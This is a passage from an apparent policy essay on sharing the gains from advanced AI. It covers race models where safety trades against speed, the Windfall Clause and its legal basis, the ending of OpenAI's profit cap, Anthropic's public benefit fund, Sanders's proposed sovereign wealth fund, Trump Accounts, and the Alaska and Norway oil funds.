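| Share for the rival who comes second | Going first | Going second | Better to go first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −30 | −100 | Yes |
| 25% | −50 | −80 | Yes |
| 40% | −62 | −68 | Yes |
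| 45% | −66 | −64 | No |
| 50% | −70 | −60 | No |

With an equal split, a rival gains nothing by reaching AGI first, so it only has to decide whether AGI is worth deploying at all. In the example, a rival acting alone would wait until AGI was worth 275, which is close to 262.5, the value at which deployment starts to produce a net gain for the two rivals combined.

A small share has much less effect. If the loser gets nothing, going first beats going second once AGI is worth 12.5. Giving the loser 10% raises that threshold only to 15.6, and raising it to 262.5 takes a share of about 48%. Sharing with the public is even less effective, because it shrinks the winner's prize without improving the loser's payoff. If the losing rival got nothing, the winner would have to give households about 95% to raise the threshold to 262.5. A modest dividend for citizens might be a good idea for other reasons,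 but in this model it would do almost nothing to slow the race.

The result depends heavily on Tan's assumption that if one rival holds back, the other will deploy anyway, so waiting offers no protection. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, both sides survive if neither attacks, and the more destructive a war would be, the more reason they have to wait. Tan also discusses a RAND Corporation model in which rivals choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, fear of a catastrophe can hold both back if it outweighs the advantage of going first.

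The equal split also works only if the rivals think they are equally safe, and many AI developers say they are more careful than their competitors. Suppose each gives its own AGI an 80% chance of being safe and the other's only 70%. With an equal split, going first is now worth −70 and going second −115, so both rush to deploy. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and calculates it for a winner-takes-all race, but it can persist under an equal split, as it does here. It gets stronger as the possible damage increases, so the developers who worry most about catastrophe may have the most reason to hurry.

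Finally, someone would have to force the winner to hand over half of the proceeds. Tan assumes that AGI would give its owner military and economic dominance over the loser, so it is hard to see who could do this. Tan's other remedy avoids part of this problem because developers would post a large sum with an independent custodian beforehand and lose it if they deployed AGI without a safety certificate. Removing the suicide region completely would require a deposit of twice the damage to each rival. Nobody could post that much for a global catastrophe, but a smaller sum would still help.

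### When firms would agree to share

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* examines whether competing firms would choose to share a prize. It adds the Windfall Clause, a pledge to give away a large share of any enormous future profits, to an earlier race model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each firm chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. A disaster leaves every firm with nothing. Safety work slows a firm down, so the winner is the firm with the highest capability after subtracting its safety level.

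How much safety the leading firm chooses depends on how far ahead it is and how much it would mind losing. Suppose it leads by 0.2 and values a dollar won by a rival at 50 cents. If the firms know one another's capabilities, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. Now suppose all the firms have pledged 65% of the prize to good causes, and each values a dollar given to those causes at 80 cents. Losing now matters much less to the leader, because the same causes get most of the money whoever wins. The leader can therefore choose complete safety, which raises its expected payoff from 0.40 to 0.87 of the prize, even though it gives most of the money away.

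Firms in the model therefore often gain by joining. In a moderately dangerous race, two firms that don't yet know who is ahead are better off pledging the entire windfall if they value a donated dollar at about 60 cents or more. Once firms know who is ahead, there is a pledge that all of them would accept if they value a donated dollar at 50 cents or more, unless the leader is already completely safe. Firms are more willing to join when they have more competitors, or more hostile ones, because there is more danger to remove. With enough competitors, they would join even if they would rather a rival kept the money than have it go to the chosen causes.

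These results require that the pledge take effect only if every competitor signs, because otherwise a firm could enjoy the calmer race without giving anything up. A single company that refuses to sign, perhaps in another country, can therefore block the pledge.

The pledge's effect on safety also depends on who receives the money. If firms saw no value in the donations, the pledge would have no effect. An American dividend like the one in Sanders's bill might reassure a developer in San Francisco but do little to reassure one in Shanghai. To slow a race between countries, the money would have to go to the losing side or to something both sides cared about.

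*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* concludes that an early pledge is credible, because firms that learn their position during the race would usually still prefer the pledge to having none. This is reassuring about firms that are still competing, but a firm that has already won no longer needs the pledge to make the race less intense. The paper acknowledges that such a firm might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it.

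The race models are a reason to doubt that distribution and safety are separate, but they give little reason to expect ordinary benefit-sharing to make developers much more careful. In these models, sharing has that effect only when it is very large, binds all developers and benefits people they care about.

### Should AI progress wait for sharing?

The strictest reading of "must" is that developers should not advance AI further until there is a system for sharing its benefits. A government could try to enforce this by refusing to license larger training runs until it had passed a law giving the public a share.

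The main argument for making AI development conditional on a sharing law is that companies want permits, electricity and chips now, and the public may have less to bargain with later. The condition would also give developers a reason to lobby for the law, when they might otherwise lobby against it.

A short delay could benefit even people who care only about their own share of the gains from AI. Suppose those gains grow at 20% a year. Stopping for a year would leave the public's share about 17% smaller at any later date. If people have a 60% chance of ever receiving that share, the delay increases their expected share as long as it raises that chance above 72%. It is very uncertain whether a delay would do so, and the calculation leaves out everyone who dies during the year from something AI might have cured.

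Rival developers are another serious difficulty with delaying AI until its benefits are shared. Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they leave the rewards for going first unchanged. If one country stopped alone to arrange a dividend, it could lose the lead to another that shared nothing. An international pause would avoid this, but governments that could agree on one would probably do better to use it to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Tan points out that the harm from delay is finite and recoverable, unlike the harm from ruin. This is a strong argument for waiting until AI is safe, but it has little bearing on whether to wait until the benefits are shared.

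A sharing condition could also let legislators who wanted to stop AI altogether prolong the pause indefinitely by blocking the sharing law. Each group of recipients would have a reason to hold out for more. Somebody would also have to decide when sharing was "in place". The pause might last months if passing a law were enough, but if households had to receive large payments first, developers would have to hand out profits that only further progress could create.

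A milder version would put conditions on particular permissions, as a state does when it approves a data centre in return for yearly payments to residents. Because a developer that refuses can build elsewhere, much less would be lost if this approach failed, but the public would also have less leverage.

The opposite worry is that sharing would make people too willing to let AI go ahead. Someone who gets a yearly cheque from AI profits loses money when a regulator delays a dangerous model, and the cheque is much easier to see than the danger. Sanders's bill would pay Americans $1,000 a year. American regulators value preventing a death at $10 million, and by that measure $1,000 is fair payment for a 1-in-10,000 chance of being killed. If the AI funding the cheque added a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, fair payment would be $10,000, and most recipients would have no way of knowing they were getting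 a tenth of that.

A fair dividend could still make people better judges of whether a risk is worth taking, because those who get nothing from AI have a reason to oppose it even when it is safe. The danger comes from tying dividends to safety decisions. A government could fund them from the whole economy, so that payments continued if regulators stopped a model. It could also require developers that share their profits to pass every safety test.

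## Promising now to share future windfalls

An AI company that expects to lose money for years can still promise to share part of a fortune it may make later. The promise takes no money from research today, and if it holds, voters won't have to win a fight to tax the richest company in history. The most detailed proposal of this kind is the Windfall Clause. Cullen O'Keefe explains in his Future of Life Institute interview that the phrase comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's institute at Oxford liked the idea but didn't pursue it because of doubts about company law. O'Keefe looked into the law as an intern in 2018, decided the doubts were mistaken, and published the full proposal with five colleagues in 2020.

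### Who pays, how much and to whom

The clause is a contract in which a firm promises to donate part of any windfall to a distributor, which spends the money. A government or a university could also sign, but *The Windfall Clause* focuses on companies. A windfall means pre-tax profits of at least about 1% of world output in a single year. Measuring profits against the world economy keeps inflation and ordinary growth from triggering the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company that had ever earned that much.

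Their example schedule works like an income tax. A firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of any profit between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of any between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, which gives these amounts:

| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in dollars | Amount owed | Owed as a share of world output | Owed as a share of profit |
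|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $120 billion | $0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | $1.2 trillion | $10.8 billion | 0.009% | 0.9% |
| 2% | $2.4 trillion | $251 billion | 0.209% | 10.5% |
| 10% | $12 trillion | $2.2 trillion | 1.809% | 18.1% |
| 20% | $24 trillion | $8.2 trillion | 6.809% | 34% |

In the fourth row, a company earning 10% of world output would donate about 1.81% of world output, or about 18% of its profits. Huang and Manning's Collective Intelligence Project essay mistakenly gives the 1.81% as a share of profits. O'Keefe and colleagues' own sample calculation confirms that such percentages are shares of output, since a firm earning 2% of world output owes 0.209% of output, which they convert to about 10% of its profits. Divided equally among 8 billion people, the donation in the fourth row would be about $270 each a year, compared with $27 under Huang and Manning's figure.

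The lowest threshold is about $120 billion of profit a year. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in November 2026, according to a news summary published with EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), so OpenAI would owe nothing even if it had no costs. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, reported about $120 billion of pre-tax profit for 2024, mostly from advertising. That was slightly above the threshold of 0.1% of world output that year. The schedule counts profits from any source, so Alphabet would have owed 1% of the small excess. A real windfall, at $1.2 trillion a year, is about ten times what Alphabet made.

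O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who should get the money, but they sketch three kinds of distributor. Experts could fund whatever projects do most for human welfare, a trust could treat every living person as an equal beneficiary, or a fund could pay teams to use AI in pursuit of the United Nations' development goals. The choice greatly affects how much each person receives. In one of their examples, a firm makes $5 trillion in 2060 and owes $488 billion, which would come to $61 each if shared equally among today's 8 billion people, or about $700 each if shared among the 700 million in extreme poverty.

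A tax could raise the same money with better enforcement, and O'Keefe and colleagues say they would welcome a good one. They would even let a broadly legitimate global tax replace the clause. They prefer a contract mainly because an American tax would mostly benefit Americans, whereas a contract can name beneficiaries anywhere. A contract also requires only a handful of companies to agree, without any legislation.

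### Why a firm would sign

Signing a pledge could help a company win customers and attract staff who want to work for a responsible employer. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. AI researchers are very unlikely to accept a discount that large in return for a pledge that may never pay out, but a much smaller one would still benefit the company.

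The fear of losing everything may be a better motive. A company that earned a windfall while millions of people lost their jobs could expect governments to tax it heavily or seize it, and a foreign government would have less reason to do so if its own citizens were due a share. There is a precedent in the Belgian Congo, where the mining company Union Minière made so much from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that its profits became a political liability. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor turned it down because he didn't want anyone to notice how large the profits were.

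The timing also suits the firm, which may gain goodwill as soon as it signs but would pay only decades later, if ever. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the cost for a firm that in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion in 2060 and owing $488 billion every year from then on. They discount future payments by 10% a year, a typical cost of capital for internet companies, and get an expected cost of $649 million. The largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave away about $414 million that year, adjusted to the same price level.

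The formula also shows how quickly the price of signing rises. In the second and third rows below, the yearly obligation is the same but the windfall is closer and more likely:

| Chance of the windfall | Years until it starts | Expected cost of signing today |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41 | $0.65 billion |
| 10% | 20 | $59 billion |
| 50% | 5 | $1,441 billion |

A board might approve the first row as a public relations expense, but no board would approve the third on those grounds. This is why O'Keefe and colleagues warned in 2020 that "the clock is ticking." Progress in AI since then has probably moved the leading companies some way down the table, but it is unclear how far, because a company can build AGI without earning a windfall if competitors build it too.

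### Whether directors may give the money away

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that, under Delaware law, directors can promise away a large part of their company's future profits without breaching their duty to shareholders. More big American companies are incorporated in Delaware than in any other state, and its courts apply the business judgment rule. They don't second-guess directors who make an informed decision in good faith, have no personal stake in it, and rationally believe that it serves the company. Goodwill is enough of a benefit to satisfy the rule.

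Gifts also have to be reasonable in size. Judges use the tax deduction for corporate giving, which covers gifts of up to 10% of taxable income, as a guide, but they have been lenient. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, a Delaware court approved a settlement that included a company's donations to a museum, even though one side estimated the gift at 15% to 17% of net income. O'Keefe describes the museum in his interview as more or less a director's personal art collection.

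A firm that earned 10% of world output would have to give away 18% of its profits, well above the 10% guide. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts should judge a decision by its expected cost when the directors made it. They compare the clause to stock options. Investors valued Facebook at $100 million in 2005, and later that year the company granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion. That would be absurd pay for running a small company, but nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth.

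Delaware courts also generally give shareholders only about three years from the signing of such a clause to challenge it, so it would almost certainly be too late to sue by the time the profits arrived.

The legal case is vulnerable because it depends on the promise being cheap. A company that tells its investors AGI is a few years away can't easily tell a judge that a share of the resulting profits is worth next to nothing. Signing might still be lawful, particularly for a public benefit corporation, which must consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. But O'Keefe and colleagues wrote for firms whose chances of a windfall were remote, and they concede that a court might depart from precedent for such an unusual contract.

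### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or beliefs. Since anyone might turn out to be poor, everyone has a reason to choose rules that treat the poor well. O'Keefe similarly argues that people who didn't know whether they would live in the first countries to industrialise or the last would probably have wanted to spread the gains of the industrial revolution more evenly.

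AI companies are behind a real veil, but a much thinner one. OpenAI doesn't know whether it will beat its rivals, but it knows that it is one of the competitors and not, for example, a farmer in Kenya. That greatly changes what a selfish firm would agree to. Suppose five equally matched firms compete for a prize of 100, so that each expects to win 20 on average. If they agree to divide the prize equally, each gets 20 for certain, which any cautious firm would prefer. If they agree instead that the winner will give half to the public, each firm's expected winnings fall to 10. Uncertainty about who will win therefore gives firms a reason to insure one another, but no reason to pay anyone outside the race unless they value what the money would do there, as some firms do in the race models.

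Agreeing early still helps the public because it makes the pledge cheaper for firms. In this example, the pledge costs each firm an expected 10 before the race and would cost the winner 50 afterwards. Goodwill, loyal staff and protection from angry governments might together be worth 10 to a firm, but they are much less likely to be worth 50. The case for early agreement therefore depends on the pledge being cheap and useful to the firm, and relies less on Rawls than it first appears to.

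The veil is a better guide to how a distributor should spend the money, although philosophers disagree about what people behind it would choose. John Harsanyi argued that they would maximise average wellbeing, whereas Rawls thought they would protect the worst-off. Given a choice between a society of ten people in which nine have an income of 100 and one has 10, and a society in which everybody has 60, Rawls would choose the second. Harsanyi would choose the first if an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, since a random place in that society would then be as good as a guaranteed income of about 79. O'Keefe finds Harsanyi's argument more convincing. A distributor who agreed with Harsanyi would look for whatever did the most good per dollar, and wouldn't necessarily start with the poorest person.

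### A promise that acts late

Huang and Manning object mainly that the clause does almost nothing until wealth is already extremely concentrated, when a company might be strong enough to escape its promise. Even if the company paid in full, the clause would leave in place whatever had made it so dominant, which is why they prefer predistribution. They understate the size of the donation by a factor of ten, but this mistake doesn't affect their objection.

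The schedule gives them more support than they claim. It applies to each firm separately, so it would capture little of a windfall that several firms shared. If one company earned 9% of world output in profit, it would owe the public about 1.6% of output. If ten companies earned 0.9% each, together they would owe only 0.08%, a twentieth as much. Each of the ten would be far richer than any company today, but between them they would give away less than 1% of their profits.

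O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated part of this. They designed the clause for one unlikely situation that other policies might miss, and never meant it to be the only policy. They also included the 1% bracket so that firms would start making small payments well before a windfall. Those payments would give the distributor practice while little was at stake, and would make it harder for a firm to argue later that it had never meant to be bound. That is useful legally, but getting used to giving away 1% of some profits does little to prepare a firm to give away 20% or 50%.

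They could also reply that a promise can help before it pays out, by reassuring people and countries that expect to lose from AI. But this only works if people believe the promise, and Huang and Manning argue that they shouldn't.

The best reply is to base the trigger on a company's market value, which O'Keefe says in his interview he has come to favour. Firms can shrink their reported profits by spending more, but they have little wish to talk down their own share price. Market value also tends to rise earlier than profit. OpenAI's own figures implied that it was worth about $500 billion in October 2025, or roughly 0.4% of a year's world output, when its profits were nowhere near the threshold. The drawback is that a company might owe a donation in a year when it had made no money. It could pay in shares instead of cash, which would make the clause a scheme for sharing ownership.

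### What became of OpenAI's cap

OpenAI, where O'Keefe worked when the report came out, had already made a promise like this. It began as a nonprofit, and in March 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) announced that the first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and that anything more would go to the nonprofit. Later investors would probably get lower limits. OpenAI predicted that success would generate "orders of magnitude more value" than the company would owe its investors and staff, so the nonprofit would receive nearly all of it. O'Keefe called the arrangement similar in many ways to the Windfall Clause.

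Even at the time, the cap looked high. TechCrunch pointed out that someone who invested $10 million would have to make $1 billion before the cap had any effect. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and *Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”* reports that Altman put the figure in "single digits" by 2021. A cap that low would have been a much more generous promise to the public.

The cap lasted six years, until OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now own the same ordinary stock, which rises in value with the company without limit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, in place of its claim on returns above the cap. Fortune (2025) put Microsoft's 27% at around $135 billion. Current and former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%.

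Whether the public lost by this depends on how well OpenAI does. Suppose, for simplicity, that investors and staff had put in $10 billion with an average cap of ten times, so that the first $100 billion of returns went to them. The nonprofit's share would then compare as follows:

| Total returns | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Foundation's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
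| $500 billion | $400 billion | $130 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.9 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

With these invented figures, the foundation does better with stock if total returns are below about $135 billion, and much worse if they are in the trillions. The cap was a promise to share the returns from enormous success, and OpenAI gave up most of it in exchange for stock the foundation could own immediately. In *Built to benefit everyone*, the board's chair, Taylor (2025), presented this as an advantage because the nonprofit would have "major resources before AGI arrives". He announced an initial commitment of $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting society against risks from AI.

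Critics thought the nonprofit had sold too cheaply. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that a fair exchange would have left it with more than half of the company. OpenAI answers that the foundation also has a warrant, a right to extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. The number of shares grows the further the price exceeds that mark. From a starting value of about $500 billion, the foundation would begin to receive shares at around $5 trillion. This restores part of the old promise if OpenAI succeeds on a huge scale, but OpenAI describes the extra stake only as "significant", so it is hard to tell how much of the promise the warrant restores.

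A tax filing valued the foundation's holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, with $140.2 billion in shares and the rest in rights to shares. That makes it the largest charity in the United States by assets, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million in 2025, or $1 for every $4,000 it held, though it had received the stake only two months before the year ended. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the foundation has since approved $1 billion of grants over eight months of 2026 and paid out several hundred million dollars.

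This history is mixed evidence about whether early promises hold. OpenAI didn't abandon its commitment outright. The nonprofit had a legal claim, the attorneys general of California and Delaware spent nearly a year discussing the change with the company, and the public ended up with a charity worth far more than the $14 million the nonprofit had on hand at the start of 2025. But the part of the promise that would have mattered most in a windfall was largely gone before there was any windfall to share.

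It failed because OpenAI needed money, not because the company had become too powerful to obey its own rules, as Huang and Manning had feared. OpenAI says that the new structure makes capital easier to raise. O'Keefe and colleagues had worried that investors would prefer firms that had made no such promise. A defender of the change can fairly say that 26% of a leading AI company is worth more than all of the excess profits of one that fell behind for lack of funds.

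Google kept a smaller promise. When it filed to go public in 2004, it said it would give about 1% of its equity and profits to a charitable foundation, and it did so the next year. But Google had to follow through only a year later, and 1% was too little to deter investors.

### What would make a promise hold

When OpenAI announced the cap, it warned that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". A binding promise can't leave such changes to the firm that made it. It needs a contract with somebody else, and under American law that contract is more likely to be enforced if the other side does something in return. A distributor could, for example, set up programmes or publicise the firm's gifts. American courts often enforce pledges to charity even without an exchange, but courts in California and New York expect somebody to have acted on the pledge first.

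The body owed the money also has to be independent of the company. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company that owed it the excess profits, and under the new structure nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The directors took outside financial advice and approved the new terms unanimously. They may have made a good bargain, but a distributor with its own directors would have had a stronger reason to hold out for better terms, and could have sued if the company had gone ahead without its agreement.

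The distributor also needs oversight. In most cases only a state attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its money, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues draw on a proposal by the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne that charities sign contracts giving an outside party the right to monitor and sue them. A trust with every living person as a beneficiary would go further by extending the right to sue to all of them, but having eight billion potential plaintiffs would create other problems.

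The contract also has to cover the obvious ways a firm could avoid paying. A firm might book its profits in a subsidiary that never signed, so the clause should count the profits of the whole group. It might sell its AI to a company outside the agreement, but the sale price would count as profit and the firm would owe a share of it. Paying the money out to shareholders first would be unlawful, since a company has to allow for its debts before it pays dividends. Spending more to reduce profit is harder to prevent, because a firm may have good reasons to put all its income into chips and data centres, and may then report little profit for years.

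None of this is much use against a firm that can defy the courts. *The Windfall Clause* suggests choosing courts whose rulings reach many countries, making the firm pay the distributor's legal costs, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the firm in a lawsuit. It also suggests giving the distributor shares in the firm. OpenAI's experience shows another advantage of shares. A cap on returns makes it harder to attract new investors, who will press to have it removed each time the company seeks investment. If an independent holder already owns a tenth of the company, new investors can take that into account in the price they pay, and they have much less to gain from reopening the deal.

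## Giving the public ownership now

The leading AI developers can be worth a great deal while making little or no profit, because they spend almost everything they earn, and sometimes more. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million, according to its securities filing. If it had pledged a tenth of that quarter's operating profit to the public, the public would have received nothing. But the company sold shares on the stock market in November, and *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) cites a press estimate that valued it at roughly $1.5 trillion, which would make a 1% stake worth about $15 billion.

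Profit is also hard to define. Anthropic reported a loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but its cash flow over the same period was positive, at $3.9 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the loss to the company's rising value. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and as the shares gained value, the notes became a bigger liability in its accounts. A company that had promised to share its profits could argue for whichever figure suited it, whereas the size of a 5% shareholding doesn't depend on how profit is calculated.

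Ownership has become the main proposal for sharing AI's benefits while AGI is still being developed, because the public can receive shares in an AI company now and income once the company can afford to pay it. The drawback is that shares give their owners no money to spend until the company pays a dividend or the owners sell.

Proposals for public ownership differ in who gives up shares, how many, who votes them, who gets paid and when. The table compares Sanders's bill, the fund OpenAI has suggested, a fund Anthropic has set up, and Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for American children.

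| Plan | Who gives | How much | Who votes the shares | Who gets paid | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Large AI companies, by law | 50% of their stock | A public commission | Everyone in America | Yearly, from company dividends |
| OpenAI's suggestion | AI companies, perhaps voluntarily | Reportedly 5% | Not settled | Every citizen | Not settled |
| Anthropic's fund | Anthropic | 5%, possibly more later | Nobody | Whoever the fund's managers choose | Not settled |
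| Trump Accounts | Government, families, employers and donors | $1,000 for each eligible newborn, plus contributions | Investment managers | The child | From age 18 |

### Half of every large AI company

Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would require AI companies with yearly sales above $200 million to hand over half of their stock as a one-time tax. The tax would also apply to any company that reached the threshold later (Newsday, 2026). A company with other lines of business would have to separate them from its AI business, so that the public got half of only the AI business.

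A seven-member commission would hold the shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders told reporters that the members could use their votes to stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion. A 5% payout would be $350 billion a year, or $1,023 for each of about 342 million people. The typical full-time worker in the United States earned about $1,200 a week in 2025, or $62,000 a year, so the dividend would be a little over four days' pay. A family of four would get about $4,100, which is useful but would replace only 7% of a lost $62,000 salary. To pay everyone $1,000 a month at the same payout rate, the fund would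 need about $82 trillion.

Even the $1,000 is doubtful at first. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable. A company that paid the public a 5% dividend would have to pay every other shareholder at the same rate. If Anthropic paid 5% on a value of $1.5 trillion, it would pay out $75 billion a year, which is more than its entire revenue, running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter.

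In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) notes that technology companies usually reinvest their profits, and that the planned 5% dividend is about ten times what their shares typically pay. At the typical rate, each American would get about $100 a year.

The fund could raise the rest by selling shares if Congress removed the ban on sales. But as Cameron points out, every sale would give up some of the influence Sanders wants. If the commission sold 5% of its holding each year, its half of each company would shrink to about a quarter after fourteen years. The payments could still grow if share prices rose by more than about 5% a year. So until AI companies made far more money, the fund would have trouble providing a steady income while keeping its control over them.

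Roll Call described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, and as of October it was still only a proposal. But it has made smaller public stakes look moderate by comparison.

### Smaller stakes, and no say

OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund in April, two months before Sanders introduced his bill. The fund would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, including people who own no investments. "Citizen" is narrower than Sanders's "everyone in America", since it would exclude a nurse who had lived in Texas for ten years on a green card. OpenAI has committed to very little, as its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

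According to Cameron, OpenAI later proposed that it and other major AI companies each give the government a 5% stake. A more recent report in the Washington Sun alleged that Altman had privately denied any such plan. Altman and Sanders have met, and people in the room told the Associated Press that the two remained far apart on the size of the public's stake. Sanders regards 5% as an attempt to "buy off the public". If every company covered by his bill gave 5% instead of 50%, the fund would hold $700 billion, and paying out 5% of that each year would give each American about $100.

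Trump also likes the idea of a public stake, though he has been vague about its terms. In June he described an arrangement in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner" of the AI companies. When TIME asked him in October about taking a stake, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." His government has already invested in as many as thirty companies, by Cameron's count, including the chipmaker Intel. The government owns those stakes, and they don't entitle any household to a payment. If Trump took shares in AI companies on the same terms, the public would benefit only through whatever the government did with the money.

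Anthropic has gone furthest in practice. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published on 18 October, the company committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholders' approval. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026) that Anthropic had transferred 846.8 million shares by the time it went public a month later. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83. For comparison, the whole public offering covered 1.127 billion shares, Anthropic (2026) announced when the offering closed.

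The board may also add up to 2% of the company to the fund each time the share price rises by half, first at $124.50, then at $186.75, and so on. The price must close above the threshold on at least 90 of 120 consecutive trading days, so a brief spike doesn't count. If the shares rose tenfold, they would pass five thresholds, and the fund could end up with nearly 15% of a company worth $15 trillion.

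This works much like the rising brackets of the Windfall Clause, with the share price as the trigger, which O'Keefe came to prefer. The important difference is that each time, Anthropic's board can decline to add anything.

The arrangement for spending the money is weaker. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the shares stay within the group until the fund gives them away or sells them. For now, Anthropic's board decides who gets the money. After the board approves separate rules for the fund, four managers will take over. Three of them, chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, are Anthropic co-founders. The fourth, Neil Buddy Shah, chairs the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors and runs a charity that expands access to health care in poorer countries. Possible uses include large gifts to nonprofits and direct payments to particular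 groups, such as workers affected by AI, but nobody outside the company has a right to any of the money.

Spending 5% of the fund's initial value each year would provide about $3.5 billion, enough to replace the full pay of 56,000 typical American workers or give every American about $10.

ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the fund and earlier pledges together dedicate roughly 20% of its stock to the public good. Much of the other 15% comes from its co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their wealth. 日本時事新聞 notes that the prospectus describes this promise as voluntary, revocable and not legally binding. The rest comes from a scheme in which the company matches shares that employees pledge to donate, which cost it $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The 5% in the fund is therefore much more secure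 than the other 15%, although the public still has to trust Anthropic's choice of recipients.

Researchers who study corporate promises have doubts about that trust. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly. Giving away shares while investors are eager to buy them is a fairly easy test.

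### An account for each child

Public ownership can also mean giving each person an investment account. Trump Accounts, which Congress created in 2025, do this for children. The government puts $1,000 into an account for each American citizen born from 2025 to 2028, and families and employers can together add up to $5,000 a year. The money goes into low-fee index funds of mostly American companies, and the child can't withdraw it before 18.

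An account is harder for a later government to raid than a common fund, and it avoids the argument over who should run a $7 trillion fund. But ownership ends up much less equal than the starting deposits. At a 7% annual return, $1,000 grows to about $3,400 in eighteen years. If the child's family also adds $5,000 at the end of every year, the account reaches about $173,000, about fifty times as much.

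Accounts like these also do little for people affected by AI in the next few years. A baby born in 2026 gets access to the money in 2044, and her mother, who may lose her job in 2028, has no account. The investments are broad, which protects the child if AI companies do badly. But index funds generally can't own a company until it joins the stock market, and Anthropic was already worth about $1.5 trillion by the time it did.

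Amodei has mentioned "universal capital accounts" as one way to support people if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Such accounts would have to include adults to help them, and would need larger public deposits and smaller private ones to narrow the wealth gap. A deposit of $20,000 for each American would cost about as much as Sanders's fund would hold.

### What Alaska and Norway did

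Supporters of public wealth funds usually point to Alaska and Norway, which have made very different choices about what to do with oil money.

In 1969 Alaska sold oil leases for about $900 million. The state spent the money within a few years, and many residents thought much of it had been wasted. In 1976, a year before the main pipeline opened, voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a permanent fund. A state corporation invests the money in shares, bonds and property around the world. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal.

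Since 1982 the state has used part of those earnings to pay an equal dividend to every resident, including children, who has lived there for a full calendar year. The first payment was $1,000. The 2025 payment was also $1,000, which was worth less than a third as much after inflation.

The dividend shrank because of a political decision, not because Alaska ran out of oil money. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, faced a budget deficit and vetoed about half of that year's payment. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that he was entitled to, because the constitution protects the fund itself and not the yearly cheque. Politicians have bargained over the size of the dividend ever since. Anyone designing an AI fund could learn from Alaska, where the public still owns the principal forty years later, but the dividend competes every year with schools and roads for the income.

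A common worry about dividends is that people will stop working. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested this by comparing Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before 1982. They found no clear effect on the share of people with jobs, while the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people cut their hours, but that recipients' local spending also creates work in shops and restaurants.

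This is good evidence that a $1,000 dividend wouldn't cause large numbers of people to stop working. It is much weaker evidence about a dividend large enough to live on, which would surely lead some people to quit. If AI were already doing most of the work, their quitting might not matter.

Norway puts the government's oil revenue into a fund that invests only abroad. The government aims to withdraw about 3% of the fund's value a year on average, which it spends through the ordinary budget rather than paying it directly to citizens. The fund holds small stakes in thousands of companies and votes at shareholder meetings, but it can't run a company and may not own more than 10% of the votes in any listed one.

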